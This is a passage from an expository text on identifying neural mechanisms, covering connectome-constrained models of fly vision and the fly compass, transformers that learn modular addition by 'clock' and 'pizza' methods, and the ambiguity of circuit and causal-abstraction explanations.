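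This guarantee holds only if the true system belongs to the family of models the researcher is fitting. Tolle and colleagues simulated three theories of how a brain makes a decision, one of which has two stable states. A linear model merged the two states into one even with data from interventions, while a non-linear model recovered all three systems, at least in its best training run. The proof also requires the recorded activity to determine the hidden variables completely. Recording 5% of a long chain doesn't meet this condition, so interventions would not necessarily correct the mistake Qian and colleagues found.

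Fitting a network to undisturbed activity can show that a proposed circuit is able to produce the recorded activity, rule out circuits that can't, and predict what the neurons will do under similar conditions. To identify the mechanism, a researcher also needs interventions or reliable knowledge about the parts. The knowledge about fixed signs and local inhibition, for example, came from earlier studies of cell types, not from the recordings that the networks were fitted to.

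A map of the connections is a more detailed constraint. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested its value on a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. They had a language model write and improve programs that predicted the activity of 36 neural units. The best unconstrained program beat standard forecasting methods on familiar kinds of visual motion, but failed on a new kind, and its connections were wrong. When they specified which connections existed, the search produced a model that handled the new motion and closely matched the connections' true signs and strengths. They also found that even the true circuit predicted badly without its sensory input, because its activity died away. Assuming that the activity would stay the same gave better predictions.

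## A model of fly vision built from the wiring diagram

Given the wiring of a simulated zebrafish, a search program could recover how its circuit worked. The fruit fly allows a similar test on a real brain, because researchers have mapped the connections in the parts that detect motion, and decades of experiments have measured the responses of many neurons there. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) gave a network this wiring and trained it to detect motion. They used the measurements from real neurons only afterwards, to check the network's units. Their network is both connectome-constrained and task-optimised, and they ran control experiments to find out what the wiring and the training each contributed.

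### What the wiring diagram supplies

Behind each of the 700 to 900 lenses in a fruit fly's eye lies a column of neurons, and each column contains mostly the same types of cell, connected in much the same way. The maps that Lappalainen and colleagues used covered only parts of this region, so they pieced the maps together and repeated the pattern across 721 columns. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each unit stands for one neuron, whose voltage V_i changes according to

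τ · dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + e_i + Σ α · σ · N_ij · ReLU(V_j)

The sum runs over every neuron j that connects to neuron i. N_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, taken from the connectome. σ is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits. A connectome doesn't include the sign, so the researchers inferred it mainly from data on which genes are active in each type of cell, and guessed for a few types. The light input, e_i, is zero for every cell except the photoreceptors. The remaining parameters are τ, which sets how quickly the voltage changes; V_rest, the voltage without any input; and α, the strength of a single synapse. Nobody had measured these across the whole circuit, so the researchers had to find them by training the model.

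To limit the number of unknowns, Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of one type share the same τ and V_rest, and that all connections between the same two types share the same α. Five synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore half as strong as ten synapses between another such pair, but they could be stronger or weaker than five synapses from a Tm3 cell. One large cell type counts as two because it has two separate parts, so there are 65 values of τ and 65 of V_rest. Adding the 604 values of α gives 734 unknowns.

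| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| The same pattern repeats in every column | 3 million |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 385,000 |
| Only the 604 observed pairs of cell types connect | 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The repeating columns reduce the number of unknowns about 700-fold, and the later steps, which rely mostly on the wiring data, reduce it about another 4,000-fold. Most brain regions aren't this regular, but in the paper's published *Peer Review File*, Lappalainen and colleagues reply that shared cell types would still help a great deal elsewhere. They estimate that a model of the whole fly brain, with about 130,000 neurons, would have about 39,000 unknowns instead of 17 billion.

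### Training on an animated film

The network's task was to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of movement at each point in an image. The researchers fed the simulated photoreceptors greyscale versions of 23 clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is known. A small separate network, the decoder, estimated the flow from the activity of about half the cell types. Detecting motion requires comparing the present image with earlier ones. The decoder received only the activity at the current moment, so the fly network had to make that comparison itself.

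Training can end at different parameter values that perform about equally well. Lappalainen and colleagues therefore trained 50 identically wired networks in the same way (an *ensemble*) and concentrated on the ten that estimated the flow best. They showed the networks the flashes and moving edges that experimenters had shown to flies, and compared the responses with those reported in 26 earlier studies.

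### How the predictions compared with recordings

Many neurons in the visual system respond mainly to either an increase in brightness (ON cells) or a decrease (OFF cells). Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction across the ensemble was right for all 32, and the network that performed best on the task was right for 30.

The ensemble also correctly predicted which cells detect motion. In the fly, T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The cells that feed into them don't distinguish directions. The ensemble reproduced all of these properties without any training on neural recordings.

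The network also suggests how a T4 cell responds more to one direction of motion than to others. The subtype T4c, which responds most to upward motion, receives excitation from cells at the centre of its patch of the image and slower inhibition from Mi4 cells slightly higher up. Suppose an edge moves one column per time step and the inhibition arrives one step late. An upward-moving edge reaches the centre at step 2 and the higher column at step 3, so the inhibition arrives at step 4, after the cell has responded. A downward-moving edge reaches the higher column at step 1 and the centre at step 2, so the excitation and inhibition arrive together and cancel.

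Voltage recordings from T4 cells had shown the same combination of fast excitation and delayed inhibition. One of the paper's referees noted that the mechanism is still disputed, because some experimenters think that motion in the preferred direction also boosts the excitation. The network matches the recordings that found only suppression. At the referees' request, Lappalainen and colleagues also simulated silencing particular cells and reported that the results matched published experiments on flies.

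Some simulated cells did not behave like the real ones. In the best networks, for example, Tm4 cells became more active after a brief flash of light, whereas real Tm4 cells become less active. The ensemble also predicted that TmY3 cells detect motion independently of T4 and T5, which experimenters had not reported. Recording from TmY3 would test the network more stringently than comparing it with published results, because the modellers already knew those results when they decided how to build and analyse the network.

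### What the wiring and the training each contributed

In one control experiment, the researchers kept the full wiring but gave the 734 unknown numbers random values and trained only the decoder. These networks still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately, but they were poor at predicting which cells detect motion and in which direction. Accurate predictions about motion therefore depended on training those numbers on the task.

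The ON and OFF predictions depended mainly on knowing which connections excite and which inhibit. In a simple chain of cells, these signs alone determine each cell's preference. If light inhibits one cell and that cell inhibits a second, light will excite the second whatever the exact connection strengths are. The perfect score on 32 cell types is therefore good evidence that the signs are right, but it provides little evidence about the trained values.

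Other controls removed some of the wiring data and let training fill in what was missing. When the researchers specified only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells, the networks predicted activity poorly. Specifying which cells connect was enough to predict which ones detect motion, but predicting their preferred direction also required synapse counts. For instance, the counts show whether a T4 cell's inhibition comes mostly from above or below, which determines whether it prefers upward or downward motion. Good predictions also required a fairly detailed classification of cells. Merging the four T4 subtypes did not make the predictions worse, but reducing all the cell types to excitatory, inhibitory and mixed made them about as poor as those from random values.

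The paper's abstract attributes the predictions to measurements of connectivity alone. A referee objected that the researchers had also used their knowledge of what the circuit computes. They also took the signs of the connections largely from gene data. It is more accurate to say the predictions required no recordings of neural activity, which is still remarkable.

Lappalainen and colleagues think the method worked partly because the fly's neurons have few connections, which leaves fewer ways to perform the task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated one network as the brain, copied its connections and their signs, but not their strengths, into a second network, and trained the second on the same digits. The median correlation between corresponding units was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had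 80%. Giving the second network rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

The referees questioned both results. The training penalised the second network for moving away from strengths that were already roughly right, so we would expect the units to match. The 0.38 could arise even if two dense networks had learned the same mechanism, because units in a dense network all have similar connections, and different units could do the same job in each network. Comparing unit 5 in one with unit 5 in the other would then miss the match. The experiment supports the idea that sparse wiring identifies what individual cells do, but it may exaggerate how much the mechanisms of dense networks differ.

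### Fifty networks with the same wiring

The 50 networks didn't all work in the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped them by how their T4c cells responded to film clips and found three clusters.

| T4c cells in the cluster | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The upward and downward networks differ in how two types of input cell, Mi4 and Mi9, respond to changes in brightness. Both types inhibit T4c, but from opposite sides. In the upward networks, as in flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. In the downward networks these responses are reversed, so a moving bright edge triggers inhibition from the other side and T4c responds most strongly to motion in the opposite direction. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, both groups of networks have the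 same entities, connected in the same way, but the entities perform different activities.

One referee concluded that wiring and a task aren't enough to predict how a circuit computes, even in a well-studied part of the brain. Lappalainen and colleagues agreed that, in general, these constraints are unlikely to single out one model. The result also bears on the argument that hard tasks leave few possible mechanisms. Estimating motion in a film is a fairly realistic task, and the networks had far less freedom than an ordinary classifier, yet at least two ways of detecting direction remained possible.

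In *FlyHack*, a single-author preprint, Dhawan (2026) found further differences by silencing the output of T4 and T5 in all 50 networks and testing whether they still estimated motion correctly. Forty of them did so on at most two of eight clips. The other ten did so on more, so they depended less on the cells that biologists regard as the fly's main motion detectors. Dhawan also searched each network for a small set of cell types that could reproduce the tuning of T4 and T5. The search succeeded in only 25 networks, and the sets differed from one network to another. When Dhawan examined six of the successful sets more closely and also required the size of the responses to be right, only two passed.

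A researcher studying an unfamiliar circuit would need some way to choose among such networks, and Lappalainen and colleagues suggest using task performance. The cluster with realistic T4c cells had the lowest average error, and across the ensemble, networks with lower errors tended to have more realistic motion tuning (r = 0.60). *From Connectome to Computation* (2026), a dissertation from the same project, also reports that the best-performing clusters typically matched experiments.

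*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, an April 2026 preprint that Dhawan attributes to Karaneen and colleagues, tested this by training new ensembles under nominally identical conditions. The new networks performed about as well as one another, but the clusters with the lowest error did not reliably match the tuning of real neurons. Small changes in performance reordered the clusters, which is understandable because the upward and downward clusters in the original results differed in average error by less than 0.4%. A correlation of 0.60 can reflect a real trend but be too weak to identify the right cluster every time.

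The optic-flow task may also be a weak constraint because these networks don't do it very well. Dhawan found that, on the same set of clips, the ten best networks had an error only about 6% lower than a program that always reports no motion, while an ordinary convolutional network with about a million trainable numbers had an error 15% lower. If anything, the comparison favours the fly networks, because some of the test clips may have been in their training data. There are more ways to perform a task poorly than to perform it well, so a harder standard might eliminate some of the wrong solutions. But perhaps no setting of the 734 numbers would meet that standard.

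### Adding a few recordings

Measuring neurons is a more direct way to choose between networks. In the fly ensemble, one fact about T4c rules out two of the three clusters, and the remaining networks also have the correct responses in Mi4 and Mi9. An experimenter could use an ensemble this way to find out which recording would be most informative.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested the limits of this approach in simulation. They built a "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and gave a "student" network the same wiring, but not the properties of the individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. The student predicted the activity of the remaining neurons well above chance, but without the wiring it failed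 to predict them.

The number of recordings needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, not on the number of neurons. A small sample may therefore be enough for a circuit of 10,000 neurons if its activity mostly varies along five dimensions. Experimenters can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first. Two of the teachers had wiring from real connectomes, one from a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the other from the adult fly's compass. But the activity of both was simulated, and the student lacked only the properties of the neurons. A model of a real brain would also have errors in the wiring and in the equations for each cell.

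Wiring data might also prevent an error that Qian and colleagues found, in which models fitted to a small share of a circuit's neurons had a line attractor when the circuit was really a feedforward chain. A model limited to the circuit's actual connections could not include the feedback that caused this error, although its unmeasured connection strengths could still be wrong.

Real circuits may not have a single correct set of synapse strengths. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated many versions of a circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm. Dhawan cites this classic demonstration as evidence that such degeneracy is common in small biological circuits. The stomach circuit has only a few types of neuron and its wiring is well known, so a complete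 connectome would not remove this kind of degeneracy.

This suggests that a modeller shouldn't expect to recover a single list of 734 numbers for the fly, since two healthy flies could have different values. Real T4c cells prefer upward motion, though, so the three clusters aren't equally acceptable. It is more useful to compare the roles that cells play, which may be the same in every fly even if the values vary.

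### Comparisons with random wiring and ordinary networks

The control experiments show that detailed wiring data improve predictions, but not whether the fly's particular wiring helps a network learn. One referee asked for a comparison with artificial wiring that was equally sparse and had similar overall statistics. Dhiman (2026) made such a comparison in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, another single-author preprint, using the simpler task of reporting the direction of a moving edge.

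The connectome had a large advantage over a random network with the same numbers of neurons and connections only when both started from values that earlier training had fitted to the connectome. From those values, the connectome's error after five training steps was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random network. When both started from the same untrained values, the random network's error was lower by 0.002. Dhiman then used a stricter control, which shuffled the connections while keeping the number into and out of every neuron the same. The error averaged 0.517 over five shuffled networks, compared with 0.516 for the connectome, and the connectome no longer stood out for its lower activity.

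Dhiman's experiment is a good warning about unfair controls, but a limited test of the wiring. It compared networks after only five and ten training steps, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues used about 250,000. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, a program that always answered zero would score 0.5, so none of the networks had learned much by then. The shuffling made 250,000 swaps of two connections each, which left at least two-thirds of the network's 1.5 million connections unchanged. The study also measured speed of learning, so it doesn't test whether the fly's wiring gives better predictions of the fly's neurons.

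Dhawan's illusions also allow a comparison between the fly networks and convolutional networks trained on the same film. In one illusion, reverse-phi, a moving pattern swaps light and dark at every step and appears to both flies and people to move backwards. With stripes repeating every 30 degrees, between 14 and 46 of the 50 fly networks signalled backward motion, depending on the speed. The convolutional networks did so too at some speeds. Swapping light and dark shifts the pattern in a way that matches backward motion, so many different motion detectors will respond to it. Responding to the illusion is therefore not good evidence that a network works like a fly, which someone who tested only the fly networks might have missed.

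A test with a stationary pattern was more revealing. When flies see stripes that brighten gradually and then darken abruptly, they turn as if the pattern were moving, and the response largely disappears if experimenters silence T4 and T5. Before running the test, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly networks would detect the same motion. Only three did so for each version of the pattern, and none did for both a pattern and its mirror image. The convolutional networks also failed. The fly networks contain T4 and T5 cells with realistic wiring, so the missing illusion suggests that their model of this part of the brain is wrong or incomplete. Dhawan suggests that training on optic flow may have taught the networks to ignore stationary patterns, but the experiments don't establish this.

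The fly networks seemed more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. At the contrasts where Dhawan had tested all five copies, reversing the direction in the fly networks' output took a change of 21–27% of the pattern's contrast, compared with 13–14% for a convolutional network with the same number of trainable parameters. Larger convolutional networks were almost as resistant, so this isn't good evidence that the wiring helps either.

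### A compass that stops working

In the fly's compass circuit, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns. The circuit is a continuous attractor, like the hand-built model of grid cells. In the October preprint *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) tested whether models of this circuit depend on which connectome they come from.

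An earlier comparison with random wiring used fully trained networks. A network with the fly's real wiring held its heading better than 29 of 30 random networks, and better than 24 of 30 random networks that kept the number of connections at each neuron. The second result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), so here too an advantage for the fly's particular wiring remains unproven.

For the new study, Yad and Nabila collected nine versions of the compass wiring. Four came from different flies. The other five came from those same flies, but their connectomes were made differently. For example, they varied in which program found the synapses in the microscope images, how thoroughly people corrected the result, or whether a filter removed weak connections. On a scale where 0 means identical wiring, the four flies differed from one another by 0.108 to 0.212. Using a different program to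 find the synapses in the same fly produced a difference of 0.084 or 0.090, depending on which version they compared it with. Some of the apparent differences between individual flies' connectomes may therefore be measurement error.

Yad and Nabila built networks from the wiring of each of the four flies and trained them to remember a heading. Of the 40 networks, 36 succeeded, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after 40 time steps. Most of these developed a ring of stable states, and such rings appeared with every fly's wiring. Silencing a type of inhibitory neuron increased the error in every network with such a ring. In this respect, the wiring and the task together gave consistent results about the kind of mechanism involved.

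But making every weight in the networks even 1% stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. A continuous attractor has to be finely balanced, because the activity that stores the heading must neither grow nor fade. If each step multiplies that activity by 0.99 instead of exactly 1, it loses a third of its strength in 40 steps.

Unsurprisingly, a network trained on one fly's wiring failed on another's. The median error for every pair of flies was between 82 and 92 degrees, about the 90 that guessing would give. Networks even failed on a different version of the same fly's wiring. Restoring weak connections that a filter had removed raised the error to between 13 and 74 degrees, although the two versions were almost identical by the researchers' measure.

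They then tried to repair the transferred networks by retraining about 30 numbers, one for each cell type, using networks that had been trained with random noise and were less precise but more robust. When only the filtering differed, the median error fell from 45 to 8 degrees. It fell only from 83 to 61 when the synapse-finding program differed, and from 88 to 57 for a different fly. Retraining can therefore correct for some differences between connectomes, but using a different synapse-finding program on the same fly was about as damaging as using a different fly.

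The real compass is sturdier than these networks. In recordings from flies in darkness, Yad and Nabila found that it drifted gradually instead of failing abruptly. Synapses in a living brain probably vary by more than 1%, so flies must have some way of keeping the circuit balanced, or a design that needs less balancing. The networks have neither. A connectome records the wiring at one moment and doesn't show how the brain adjusts it. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, therefore calls a simulation built from one "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain.

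The vision model may be less fragile than the compass, because detecting motion requires memory for only a fraction of a second and so doesn't need such an exact balance. Lappalainen and colleagues assembled their connectome from partial maps, but two groups have since produced complete connectomes of the fly's optic lobe. Rebuilding the model from each would show whether its predictions depend on which map is used.

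## Small networks trained on modular addition

The fly's connectome didn't include the strengths of its synapses, so Lappalainen and colleagues had to find them by training. With a trained AI model, anyone who has the model's file can read every weight. Researchers can also record every unit without noise, silence any combination of units and repeat an experiment exactly. If missing data were the only obstacle to mechanistic explanation, a small trained network would be easy to explain.

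Networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, are a standard test of this. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3, because seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. In general, a + b modulo n is the remainder when a + b is divided by n.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had one layer of attention, which combined the two numbers, followed by 512 hidden ReLU units. It output a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

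Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at an angle of 240° and 7 at 210°. Their sum is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is three o'clock. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. It then adds the angles using the identities

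cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

and scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise, but with a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while at k = 35 it scores −0.99. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scored high on all of them.

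The weights support this account. When Nanda and colleagues broke down the network's representations of the 113 numbers into waves, only six frequencies were noticeably strong, and the later layers used only five significantly. The weights from the hidden units to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

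The researchers also intervened on the network, measuring its error with the same −ln(p) score that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. The intact network's error was about 0.0000002. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Deleting only the ten patterns from the hidden units' activity raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than the roughly 4.7 that would result from spreading the probability evenly over the 113 answers.

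Nanda and colleagues ran similar tests throughout training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's error hardly changed on either the training pairs or new ones, but removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed its performance on the training pairs. The network was replacing memorised answers with the rotation method long before the change showed in its error.

These tests are strong evidence that the network builds its answers from waves in a + b, but they show less about how it produces those waves from separate waves in a and b.

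### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can do this in at least two ways. They compared two kinds of transformer trained to add modulo 59, both of which reached perfect accuracy. The first kind had ordinary attention, which makes multiplication possible because it can scale one number's contribution by an amount that depends on the other number. In the second kind, they held the attention constant, so the network could only add the two numbers' representations before passing them to the ReLU units.

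Zhong and colleagues call Nanda's method, which multiplies cosines and sines, the *clock*. They found that the network with constant attention used a different method, the *pizza*, which begins with the point halfway between the two numbers. The coordinates of this point are

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 lies at 225°, measured clockwise from 12. Doubling the angle gives 450°, which is three o'clock. The point halfway between 4 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, at 45°, and doubling that also gives three o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 3 on the clock has its halfway point on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like pairs of pizza slices. The network can double the angle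 using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. ReLU units compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The two methods give slightly different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza method is the halfway point's distance from the centre. This is 0.97 for 7 and 8, but only 0.26 for 4 and 11. It is zero for numbers directly opposite each other, and the method fails because all such pairs share the same halfway point. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two of 59 equally spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

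Because of this factor, the score for the correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. To tell the two methods apart, Zhong and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference, averaged this over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation for all pairs. They call the result *distance irrelevance*. A value near 0 suggests a pizza network and a value near 1 a clock network.

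They also measured how a score changes when either number's representation changes slightly. A pizza network adds the representations, so changing either has the same effect. A clock network multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

| | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the two effects (1 = identical) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
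| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Constant attention largely guarantees that the two effects will be similar, so distance irrelevance is better evidence for the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also treat it as the deciding measure. When they reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

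Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a larger share. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, would allow for this much variety in a task as easy as modular addition.

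### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one scheme. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares this scheme to identifying a number by its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, 3 is the only hour that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. Two modules of grid cells could identify any of 12 positions in a corridor in the same way. This works whenever the divisors have no common factor, by the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but McCracken and colleagues think that the networks do something similar. Each hidden unit responds to a range of answers that are neighbours on one of the circles, and the ranges for different circles overlap at the correct answer.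 The number of circles grew only with the logarithm of n, as their theory predicts.

This claim is compatible with Zhong's. McCracken and colleagues describe an abstract template and accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry it out, much as two programs can use the same search method but store their data differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They examined two of Zhong's trained networks, a clock and a pizza, looking at the totals that hidden units compute before applying ReLU. For units that shared a frequency, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both networks, and the points for all pairs of numbers formed a filled disc. Averaging two points on a circle gives a disc, whereas adding their angles would give only the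 circle. This suggests that the supposed clock network also passed averages to its hidden units.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern in hundreds of other networks. One design, which kept the two numbers' representations separate until the hidden units, produced a torus instead. The disc is a flattened version of that torus, so they regard all the designs as ways of mapping a torus to a circle. They also prove that a clock can't arise if each hidden unit's total is a wave in a plus a wave in b. But this assumption already excludes the multiplication that defines a clock, so the argument depends on how well the assumption describes real networks.

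It describes them well but not perfectly. Some hidden units in the networks with ordinary attention also had a component that depended on a + b, which requires multiplication, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the attention acts as a weak non-linear step. Zhong's measures didn't always separate the two designs, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still class the difference between them on the similarity of the two effects as "very strong". The shared disc also doesn't explain Zhong's earlier result that, when a single circle remained, the pizza network failed completely for certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

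Who is right depends on the level of description. The networks share an overall strategy of placing the numbers on several circles and combining the results. They also mostly share what the hidden units receive, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have the better evidence on this point because they looked at those units directly. The networks differ in how much multiplication the attention does, which affects which mistakes they make when a researcher removes some of the circles. Zhong's clock network is probably best described as a pizza network whose attention does part of the multiplication. It is less clear whether any of this applies to the networks that didn't arrange their numbers in circles.

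### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The researchers in this dispute had ample data, because they could read every weight. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation if someone could check every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, the rule that networks A and B computed earlier, and tried two common ways of explaining the network.

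One way is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out which logical operation each of its units performs. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that were consistent from layer to layer, for a total of 45,543.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for units that behave like its variables. Suppose the algorithm first computes whether at least one input is on. A researcher runs it on two inputs, copies that intermediate value from one run into the other, and notes the new output. The researcher then does the same in the network, copying the activity of the corresponding units. If the network's output always agrees with the algorithm's, the match is perfect. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including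 some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical rules at once reduced the number of explanations, as the contravariance principle would suggest, but the effect was no longer significant beyond four rules. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

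The problem is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. A circuit passes if it works after the researcher removes everything else, but that doesn't show that the whole network relies on it. Finding 85 such circuits may only mean that the network has redundant parts. Researchers also had to label every unit with a yes-or-no operation. If a unit's activity on the four inputs is 0, 1, 1 and 2, a researcher can label it OR or AND depending on the threshold, though it would be more accurate to say that the unit counts how many input bits are 1. But neither point rules out the 159 matches, which passed a test based on interventions.

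Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not mind having many explanations, provided they all work. That is reasonable unless two of them disagree about a case that matters. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help much, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. A better option is to require evidence that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out make no difference. This is one test of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the system performs and doesn't just match its outputs.

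Perhaps some of the disagreement is harmless. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions, and physicists don't see this as a failure. Large language models may also be less ambiguous than toy networks, though Méloux and colleagues fairly reply that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

### When any algorithm fits any network

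Matching an algorithm to single units is often too strict, because a network may spread one variable over many units. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's activity into new coordinates and back without losing information. They assign some of the new coordinates to each variable in the algorithm, copy the values of those coordinates from one run to another, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. If it does, they call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network. The maps are usually linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' activities.

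Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different hidden activity, so the activity identifies the input, and that every possible output has some hidden activity that produces it. A flexible enough map can therefore work out the input, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and convert the result into activity that makes the network give the required answer, while the network contributes almost nothing to the match.

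Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with language models whose weights were still random. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the name "Anna". With non-linear maps, the algorithm's predictions about swaps were right 100% of the time, even though a random network can't do the task. Small trained models that couldn't do the task also matched the algorithm.

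Linear maps avoid the problem, but they work only if the network stores its variables linearly, which nobody can guarantee. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a restricted map may miss the real mechanism, a flexible one may indicate a mechanism the network doesn't have, and there is no principled way to choose between them. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether weighted sums are too flexible or too strict for comparing networks with brains.

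*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The lack of known cases is a reason to use only linear maps with language models. The paper treats the choice of map as part of the larger question of which kinds of intervention should count as evidence that a system carries out an algorithm.

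Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem, however. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also find false pathways, which imitate a variable by linking features that have no causal connection. In one experiment, a map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations were less likely to find false pathways, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that a network and an algorithm can match under every corresponding intervention even when this doesn't show where each variable is in the network. The paper defines a stricter match that requires a separate block of coordinates for each variable.

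Sutter found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as a language model's training progressed. This suggests a practical control, which is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm matches the trained network much better, training has probably produced something like it, but if it matches both perfectly, the map accounts for the match.

### From finding information to finding its role

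In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that many disputes about mechanisms arise because researchers base conclusions on the wrong kind of evidence. They separate several steps that neuroscientists learned over decades to distinguish.

Finding information in a system doesn't show that the system uses it. In people, researchers can read the category of a viewed object from activity in many visual areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise it. Similarly, the modular addition network's representations of numbers contained six strong frequencies, but later layers used only five significantly.

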